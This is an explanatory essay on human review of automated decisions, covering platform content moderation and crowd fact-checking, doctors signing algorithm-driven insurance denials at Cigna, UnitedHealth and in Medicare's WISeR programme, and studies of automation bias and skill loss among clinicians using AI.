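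A better test would have fluent speakers re-review a random sample of decisions, including posts that the platform left up, without seeing the original verdict. Meta and X both audit samples internally, and companies can also plant test cases with known answers. Publishing the results for each language would be much more informative than publishing the number of reviewers.

### Which posts AI is replacing

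TikTok has cut its EU moderation staff by about 41% since the first half of 2024, although it added 64 people in early 2026. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million uploads for breaking its rules, 94.1% of them without human review. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated detection rose from 49% in 2023 to 90% for violations involving mental and behavioural health, and from 38% to 77% for those involving young people's safety.

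These percentages do not show how much harmful content TikTok missed. Suppose software finds 900 violations, moderators find another 100, and 1,000 go unnoticed. Software has found 90% of the known violations but only 45% of all violations. If TikTok dismissed its moderators, the 90% would rise to 100%, even though TikTok would catch fewer violations.

Meta has also planned to replace human moderators with AI. It says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has begun deploying more advanced systems after testing whether they enforce its rules more accurately. Social Media Today suggests that the fall in Meta's EU staff may be part of this change.

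The case for using AI is fairly strong in small languages. If a platform has no Maltese speaker on duty, the realistic alternatives may be an English speaker reading a translation or no review at all. A model that reads Maltese tolerably well at any hour could be better than either. It could also spare people from looking at child abuse and violence all day.

Besides deciding individual cases, moderators help train and test AI models. Meta's reviewers label which rule a post breaks, and the company trains its models on those labels. Before launching new software, Meta runs it without letting it act on posts and has reviewers check what it would have done. X similarly has people check a sample item by item. A platform with no reviewers fluent in a language would find it hard to tell whether a new model worked in that language. It would also lose the junior staff it might have promoted to specialist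 roles.

Several jobs therefore still need people. Meta said in its 2025 report that human reviewers handled all notices of allegedly illegal content except duplicates, which received the original decision. Snapchat uses no automation to review notices from "trusted flaggers", which are organisations officially recognised for their expertise in illegal content. EU law requires qualified staff to supervise the handling of complaints. Specialists also handle escalated cases, write the rules and audit the software. These jobs require more judgment than the first-line roles that companies are cutting, so a generalist who applies rules well is likely to become less useful to them than someone who knows a region or a field of law.

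### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Platforms could also get human judgment from ordinary users. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen, Antonio Arechar and colleagues tested this with 207 news articles that a Facebook algorithm had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article and rated its accuracy. The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each recruit rated 20 of the articles after seeing only the headline and first sentence or so.

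The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.62 on average, so they often disagreed. When roughly 10 to 15 laypeople, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, gave ratings without doing any research, their average correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

The advantage of laypeople in the study comes from averaging their judgments, so the study does not show that one layperson is as good as one fact-checker. If each person is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 15 will be right about 79% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each person's accuracy to 40%, the majority will be right only about 21% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

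How independently people judge and what they know therefore matter more than the size of the crowd. Fifteen people who have all seen the same false rumour are about as reliable as one. Political balance helps because mistakes that favour opposite sides partly cancel out, but it does not help when neither side understands the subject. A balanced American crowd would probably have misread the Pakistani speech.

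The results were less encouraging for breaking news. For *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), William Godel, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues had laypeople and fact-checkers judge 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple averages of the crowd's answers nor machine learning models built on them matched the professionals. Both methods worked best with ratings from people who knew a lot about politics, which suggests that domain expertise matters even in a crowd. The results may differ from Allen's because the stories were so new that readers had little earlier coverage to compare them with.

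### Community Notes

X's Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays those that win support from people who usually disagree. Stefan Wojcik, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues at the company described the method in 2022. The model predicts each rating as

average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

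The software estimates all of these values from past ratings. If only left-leaning people like a note, the viewpoint term can account for its support, and its estimated helpfulness stays low. If people on both sides like the note, viewpoint cannot explain its support, so the estimate rises. X initially displayed a note once its estimated helpfulness reached 0.40. The system thus builds in some of the political balance that Allen's team had arranged by hand.

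It cannot fully reproduce the experiment, because contributors choose what to rate. Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found in 2022 that contributors were more likely to rate posts from the other political side as misleading and notes from that side as unhelpful. Requiring agreement across viewpoints hides many one-sided notes, but it also delays or blocks accurate ones. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never became public.

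The delay makes notes less effective. Isaac Slaughter, Axel Peytavin and colleagues estimated in 2025 that attaching a note cut later reposts by about 46%, but cut reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%, because most of the spread happened before the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues had earlier found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced the system widely, and they also suspected that notes came too late.

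Volunteers who write Community Notes also depend on professional fact-checkers. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found that notes cited fact-checking organisations up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with its own version of Community Notes in 2025. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers, volunteers may have fewer reliable sources to cite.

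Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the board will advise on how to introduce the system in other countries. A country may have several political divisions that matter more than left and right. In Pakistan, a note on the parliamentary speech would have needed enough contributors who read Urdu and follow Balochistan's politics, including both supporters and opponents of the army.

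## Doctors who review AI-assisted insurance denials

The people who sign medical denials for American health insurers usually have a licence, which content moderators don't need. They work in *utilisation review*, in which an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it. The insurer may decide before treatment, when a doctor requests *prior authorisation*; during a nursing home stay, when it sets how many more days it will cover; or after treatment, when the bill arrives.

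Former executives told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that staff typically enter a claim into the insurer's system, a nurse screens it, and then a doctor employed by the insurer, called a medical director, reviews it. Many states require a medical director to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Software can do parts of the job, such as approving simple requests, flagging claims that look wrong or predicting how long a patient will need care. If the software recommends a denial, a person normally still has to sign it.

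### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at Cigna, an insurer that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. Cigna had listed the diagnoses for which it would accept certain tests and procedures. Software compared each claim with the list and marked mismatches for denial. This is closer to a lookup table than to a modern AI model, so review can become a formality even when the software is simple.

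Medical directors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records, according to former employees. A doctor who used to work there said signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken about 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 78 full-time doctors for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. At five minutes each, those would have taken about 10,000 hours, but the two months have only 1,416 hours.

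The doctors who signed the denials were licensed and could formally refuse to sign. But they had almost no information about the patient, so they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims did not include the patient's race and gender. With so little information, a leading specialist would have been no better able to spot a wrong denial.

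One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain, and a blood test confirmed the deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which made little sense, since a patient needs the test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

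None of this required rare expertise. The second refusal is perhaps more worrying than the first, because that doctor cited the patient's records and still got the answer wrong. The outside doctor did not work for Cigna, which may have made it easier to disagree, though one case can't show that this was the reason for the disagreement.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to pay for routine screenings faster and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. Cigna also pointed out that PxDx reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. They do not block the treatment under review, but a patient who has to pay $350 for one test may decide against the next.

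### Why Cigna did not open the files

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it then paid for without review, to the PxDx list. In a company presentation, it estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. But former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. If both figures are right, the change would have saved Cigna money only if doctors denied the claims without opening the files.

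Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the development of PxDx, defended it by saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. Reviewing each one by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors, which he thought would add needless expense to medicine. If PxDx were accurate enough, a doctor's review would add little, but Cigna could then have told customers that it applied a fixed rule instead of sending them letters signed by a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims, but that system does not reject claims on medical grounds.

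Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong. If 5% of those 30,000 patients appealed and all of them won, Cigna would correct 1,500 errors and leave 28,500. Patients with a strong case may appeal more often, but their appeal rate would have to be many times higher than 5% to make up for the lack of a first review.

Patients have sued Cigna in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they say the company broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In the amended complaint, which Ziegler (2026) quotes, they argue that Cigna had guaranteed its members an individual review by a physician. One of the patients' lawyers writes in The Contrarian's *Pretending AI Tools Are Doctors Will Harm Millions on Medicare* that courts have let this case and similar ones against UnitedHealth and Humana go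 forward.

### The UnitedHealth lawsuit over nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns patients who need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. nH Predict estimates how long each patient will need this care. UnitedHealth acquired the tool in 2020, when it bought naviHealth for more than $1 billion. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of proper review to cut off care. Both patients had belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to government-run Medicare.

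The lawsuit followed an investigation by STAT, a health news organisation. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee could hardly ever depart from the projection, however well they knew the case. If it applied to an average, they could extend one patient's stay by shortening another's.

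Such a target would undermine review differently from PxDx. A nurse or doctor could read the whole record and recognise that the projection was wrong, but the target would discourage them from using their authority to override it, much as management pressure discouraged Poland's employment advisers from overriding their algorithm.

Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that owns naviHealth, denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson describes it as a guide to what help a patient may need and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. This is compatible with STAT's account, because a tool with no formal role in a decision can still determine it if managers judge staff by how closely they follow the tool.

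The complaint also alleges that patients win more than 90% of their appeals, which the plaintiffs present as the tool's error rate. But it says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Together, these figures imply that at least 0.18% of denials were wrong, and they provide very little information about the rest.

In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any about whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

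The case has not reached trial. In August 2026 UnitedHealth was seeking to add a new defence, and the plaintiffs objected that expert evidence was due within weeks. According to their filing, *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the parties had not yet argued whether the case could proceed as a class action. The filing also restates the theory that members paid premiums for a claims-review service and would have paid less if they had known nH Predict would replace it. If that theory succeeds, an insurer that failed to provide the human review it promised could owe money even to members whose claims it paid.

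### What the law asks of the reviewer

Several states have responded with laws on AI and medical necessity. California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025 and Arizona's HB 2175 in July 2026. Washington, Iowa and Utah passed theirs in 2026. The table compares the California and Arizona laws with the federal rules for Medicare Advantage and for WISeR, a Medicare trial that began in 2026.

| | California | Arizona | Medicare Advantage | WISeR |
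|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Physician or other licensed health professional | Medical director | Physician or other health professional | "Appropriately licensed" clinician |
| Specialty | Competent in the specific clinical issue | Not specified | Appropriate expertise | Relevant clinical expertise |
| State of licensure | Medical director licensed in California oversees the process | Arizona | Any US state | Not specified |
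| Independence | Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | Must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Not specified | Company must disclose and resolve conflicts of interest |
| Reading the record | Must consider the patient's history and circumstances | Must review each denial individually | Must consider the patient's history and clinical notes | Must check the request against Medicare's coverage criteria |

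PxDx is a useful test of these requirements. A licence requirement would have changed nothing, because Cigna's reviewers already had licences. Neither would a specialty requirement, because specialists can sign denials just as quickly as other doctors. Arizona's ban on relying solely on a recommendation would have outlawed batch signing, and so would California's duty to consider the patient's history. Lawmakers who want substantive review should therefore focus mainly on the requirements in the last two rows.

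Requiring doctors to hold a licence in the patient's state settles who can discipline them, though it does not make them better at judging claims. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board could investigate an insurer's medical director for deciding that a patient's gallbladder surgery was unnecessary. A doctor who might have to defend a denial before a medical board has a reason to open the patient's file. But a national insurer then needs reviewers licensed in every state that has this requirement, including for rare conditions that only a few doctors understand well.

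"Independent judgement" is hard to enforce because a regulator cannot see what a doctor was thinking, but review time is easier to check. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled, and a regulator who asked for these could have spotted the problem with simple arithmetic. A minimum review time would be a crude rule, since some denials are simple and a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. But a regulator could reasonably investigate anyone who averages a few seconds per case.

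State laws also have limited reach. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans or large employers' self-funded health plans, which cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. Federal rules for employer plans do require that the person deciding an appeal be neither the original reviewer nor that reviewer's subordinate. If the appeal depends on medical judgement, this person must also consult a professional with appropriate training in the field.

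### Does the reviewer need the same specialty?

Many physicians want a stricter rule requiring the reviewer to have the same specialty as the doctor who requested the treatment. They complain about having to justify spinal surgery to a reviewer who has never treated a spine. In surveys by the American Medical Association, only about one in six physicians say the insurer's doctor often or always has the right qualifications. These physicians aren't neutral, because they have just had to argue for their patients' treatment, but they can probably tell when the insurer's doctor doesn't understand the procedure.

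The argument for specialist reviewers is strongest when the written criteria leave room for judgement. An insurer might cover knee surgery only after "adequate" physiotherapy. A general physician might just count the sessions, while an orthopaedic surgeon would know when more of them would be pointless. A specialist may also know that a guideline is out of date.

Insurers object to requiring a reviewer from the treating doctor's specialty because specialists are expensive and scarce, and waiting for one would delay decisions. Specialists have often helped write the criteria, and many denials depend on facts that any clinician can check, such as whether the patient had a scan. "Same specialty" is also difficult to define, since anaesthetists, neurologists and rehabilitation doctors all give spinal injections for pain. The Medicare Advantage rules require the reviewer to have appropriate expertise,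 but not always the same specialty as the treating doctor.

Requiring reviewers to be specialists in the same field may lead to too many approvals. In the 1990s James Kahan and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, compared expert panel members' ratings of whether medical procedures were appropriate. Doctors who performed a procedure tended to rate it as appropriate more often than primary-care doctors did. A same-specialty rule would therefore probably lead to fewer denials. However, the comparison could not establish which group was right, so some of the extra approvals might be for care that patients did not need.

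In 2022, the federal health department's inspector general reported that 13% of the prior authorisation denials it sampled from Medicare Advantage plans met Medicare's coverage rules. A physician or other appropriate professional already had to review such denials, so professional review left many errors. KFF, a health policy research group, has found that patients and doctors appeal only about one in ten prior authorisation denials in these plans, and that insurers overturn roughly four in five of the denials appealed. Neither organisation compared generalists with specialists, so these findings are little help in deciding whether a reviewer's specialty matters. An insurer could compare the two groups by sending a random sample of proposed denials to both and having an independent panel judge the cases where they disagree.

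Until someone runs that test, it is probably best to let a generalist approve any request but require a specialist for denials that depend on clinical judgement. If software proposes 1,000 denials, and a generalist approves 300 of those requests and finds that another 500 plainly lack a required document, the specialist has to read only 200. This would reserve scarce specialists for the cases where their knowledge matters, similar to the way X escalates difficult posts.

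### Who may refuse care under WISeR

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) programme on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Original Medicare, which the government runs directly, had rarely required prior authorisation. Under WISeR, a technology company in each state reviews requests for about a dozen services, including knee arthroscopy for arthritis, spinal steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors may skip the request, but the company then reviews their claim before Medicare pays.

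CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets software approve a request by itself, but only a human clinician with relevant expertise may refuse one. It gives the example of a board-certified orthopaedic surgeon reviewing resubmitted requests for knee arthroscopy, but does not say that the clinician must always be a physician. CMS states that the companies employ these clinicians themselves.

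If the company refuses a doctor's request, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes automatic approval "wherever possible" as an aim.

Requiring a person only for refusals makes sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. However, the reviewer can correct only wrong refusals, because they never see the requests that the software wrongly approved. Shortly before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was not ready and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. This may have wasted money, but it was safer than automatic refusal.

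The rule has a gap, because a contractor can delay care without denying it, and no clinician has to sign a delay. Contractors should normally answer within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to internal records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain as they waited. California's law bars insurers' software from delaying care as well as denying it.

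### Paying contractors a share of the savings

Medicare's ordinary claims contractors receive payment for the cost of their reviews, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. WISeR contractors instead earn a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the steps, which amount to

payment = average cost of the service × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier.

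The discount allows for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. If Medicare used to refuse 3% of claims for a service, the discount is 3%. The payment rate can be as high as 20%, according to an EFF statement quoted by Courthouse News. At those rates, refusing a $5,000 service could earn the company $5,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $970, while approving it would earn nothing.

CMS has tried to limit this incentive. It audits decisions, pays only once per patient and service however often the doctor resubmits, and takes the money back if an appeal succeeds. It can also terminate a contractor that performs badly. But the records EFF obtained show that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. The largest cut reduces the $970 to $873. Even then, a company would earn more than before if the number of its refusals that were not overturned rose by more than about 11%.

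Taking back payment after an appeal helps only if somebody appeals. If a patient gives up on a necessary operation, the contractor keeps the same payment it would have received for refusing an unnecessary one. The audits are therefore the more important safeguard, and their value depends on how many refusals CMS checks and how harshly it treats errors.

The share of savings goes to the company, and individual clinicians may be on ordinary salaries. But the company decides how many cases they get and whether to renew their contracts. An orthopaedic surgeon working there has the right expertise, but the employer profits when care is denied.

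CMS has a reasonable case for trying to reduce waste. Original Medicare generally pays doctors for each service, which encourages unnecessary ones, and its advisers estimate that it spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Contractors that only recover their costs have little reason to look hard for waste. CMS could pay them a fixed fee per case, plus a bonus for agreeing with independent auditors on both approvals and refusals. This would give them a reason to look for waste without rewarding refusals.

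### Enforcement and the vote in Congress

In the first three months of WISeR, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. CMS picked services prone to overuse, so a high refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong, but the reviewers' workload is worth checking. Reviewing 20,000 refusals at 15 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, which is about three months of full-time work for ten clinicians. If the two companies employed far fewer, CMS would have good reason to suspect nominal review.

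Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS has already confronted four of the six contractors. It told Genzeon in New Jersey that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and told Zyter in Arizona it had learned that the company had sent no decision letters. It questioned Virtix about its blank or incomplete letters and its pattern of denials. It demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter said its technical problems had not affected clinical review.

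This is faster enforcement than the lawsuits against insurers have produced, but most of it concerned lateness and paperwork, which an agency can easily check from outside. To find out whether the clinicians' judgement was sound, CMS would have to reread the patients' files.

In May 2026 GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it, although the health department had argued that its notice was only guidance. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. A House committee had approved a spending bill that would have cut off WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and lawmakers could use the next spending law to end the programme.

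## Clinical experience and the detection of AI errors

To test doctors who use diagnostic AI, researchers have given the same cases to doctors with different backgrounds, planted mistakes in the AI's advice and counted how many the doctors rejected. An insurer could test the doctors who sign its denials in much the same way. In the studies, more experienced doctors usually reject more of the mistakes, but they still accept many. Experience also poorly predicts who will do better work with an AI overall.

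### Wrong advice on X-rays and mammograms

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often read such X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

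About 28% of the radiologists rejected both of the AI's wrong suggestions, and another 28% got both cases wrong. Among the other doctors, about 17% rejected both suggestions and 42% got both cases wrong. These figures imply that the radiologists caught about half of the errors and the other doctors about 38%. Training in the relevant specialty helped, but less than a hospital might expect given the extra years it takes.

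The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Employers might therefore gain little by hiring people for their scepticism about AI. More experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but none of the personal characteristics measured in the study significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

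*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different levels of experience. They rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies each group's two rates to those 40 mammograms.

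| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied errors in 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, though they still missed more than half. When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. Copying every suggestion would have produced 12 errors, and only the most experienced group made fewer, by a small margin. This count is harsh, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart and many of the errors were probably small disagreements. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions that the suggestions did not come from a real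 product, so the figures cannot be applied directly to hospitals.

Experience seems to protect best against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, one expert who was unusually unwilling to follow the AI could have a large effect on the result.

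Disease that the AI has missed is a different problem, because nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to look again, and clinical knowledge is of little use if the doctor does not look at the tumour. The radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists also fixed their gaze less often and for less time in those cases.

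### Why experience does not predict who gains from AI

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) measured how a real AI affected radiologists' performance across all cases, including those the AI got right. The 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings in chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's predictions and sometimes without. Some became more accurate with the AI, and others became less accurate.

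Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would improve with AI assistance. The researchers combined the three in a model to identify the radiologists who should benefit most. That group's average error fell by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale, while everyone else's fell by 0.09. The AI's accuracy mattered much more, and its errors made the radiologists less accurate.

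Radiologists who did badly on their own did not reliably gain more from AI either. Chance can make it look as if they did. If two equally skilled radiologists each read 30 X-rays alone and one has bad luck, that radiologist will probably do better on a second reading with or without help, so AI will appear to help weaker readers more. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they deliberately left out this step, a strong but false correlation between skill and improvement appeared.

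These results are compatible with the mammogram experiment. Suppose an AI helps a junior doctor correct nine mistakes but misleads them into five new ones, while it helps a senior doctor correct five and misleads them into one. The senior doctor is much better at resisting bad advice, but both end up with four fewer errors.

Other studies have found larger gains for less experienced readers. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found this pattern in several of the 13 studies that gave suitable figures for individual readers, although many of the experience groups contained only one person. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, AI raised the sensitivity of senior residents (doctors late in their specialist training) from 55.4% to 64.1%. Consultants' sensitivity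 rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance. The residents with AI still found a smaller share of cancers than the consultants did without it.

The most likely explanation is that experts have fewer mistakes left to correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 other doctors, the radiologists were already right about most of the cases, so they had little room to improve. Experts can still improve a lot on hard cases. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases of air trapped around the lung.

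Specialty may matter more than seniority, since years of practice in another field apparently did little to reduce physicians' need for help in one study. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compared physicians' treatment choices for stroke patients with and without advice from language models. The advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 4.0 for junior doctors from outside the specialty and by 3.2 for senior doctors from outside it, while expert specialists did not improve significantly.

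### Planted errors in language model advice

A language model usually gives reasons for its answer, which could help a doctor spot a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

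The physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop in performance in those cases was probably about twice as large as the averages suggest. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, though this was optional.

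*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes a wrong answer convincing. The study tested 46 dermatology physicians, 33 of whom had at least four years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

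Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no cited passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so persuasive citations may simply have accompanied harder questions. Still, the result suggests that a knowledgeable doctor could easily mistake a passage about the right disease and drug for proof when it lacks the fact that would settle the question. Other kinds of explanation may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of its recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

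A doctor may also recognise the right answer and fail to act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents assessed breast images alongside AI estimates, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. Testing the residents only on their choice of category would have missed most of the problem.

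Planting errors makes an experiment efficient but makes the AI far less reliable than one a hospital would buy. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a trial in which the AI displayed a wrong answer in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings of lung tissue. With the AI, readers corrected 477 wrong diagnoses and lost accuracy in 32 readings. Only 12 of those 32 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Automation bias therefore did little total harm in this trial, though the readers knew they were taking part in one.

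### Does AI training close the gap?

The Pakistani physicians had domain expertise and a general education in AI, but they may have lacked system knowledge, because the course may not have taught them where ChatGPT-4o fails in diagnosis.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have had this training. The course may still have helped, since everyone in the trial had taken it and an untrained group might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial, of 60 physicians, but all of them had also received AI training.

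Preparing radiologists to use a specific AI system has not fully solved the problem either. Before the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the radiologists received training on the AI system they would use and saw examples of its predictions, but its errors still made them less accurate.

The mammogram experiment initially misled radiologists about the AI's reliability. Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust a system that was then wrong 30% of the time. A hospital could accidentally mislead its staff in the same way if the vendor demonstrates a product on cases it handles well.

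Gaube and colleagues suggest letting doctors practise on test cases chosen to show a system's weaknesses as well as its strengths. This seems more promising than a general course because it would give doctors something specific to look for. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning doctors to no training, a general course or practice on the system's real failures. They could then plant new errors and count how many the doctors detect and how often they wrongly override the system.

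Domain expertise would still be necessary. Some of the X-rays that Gaube's team used had abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where human readers often miss things, and wrong advice was especially harmful in those cases. A doctor who knew that the AI was weak in those areas would look more carefully, but would also need the skill to recognise the abnormality.

### Loss of skill after routine AI use

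Doctors who rely on an AI may gradually lose the skills they need to check it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The endoscopists had practised for 28 years on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen and used it in some examinations but not others.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a comparison of doctors' unassisted colonoscopies before and after they were given AI software. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software.

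The software may not have caused the whole drop. Zhou notes that the patients in the two periods differed in sex and sedation use, and probably in other ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.

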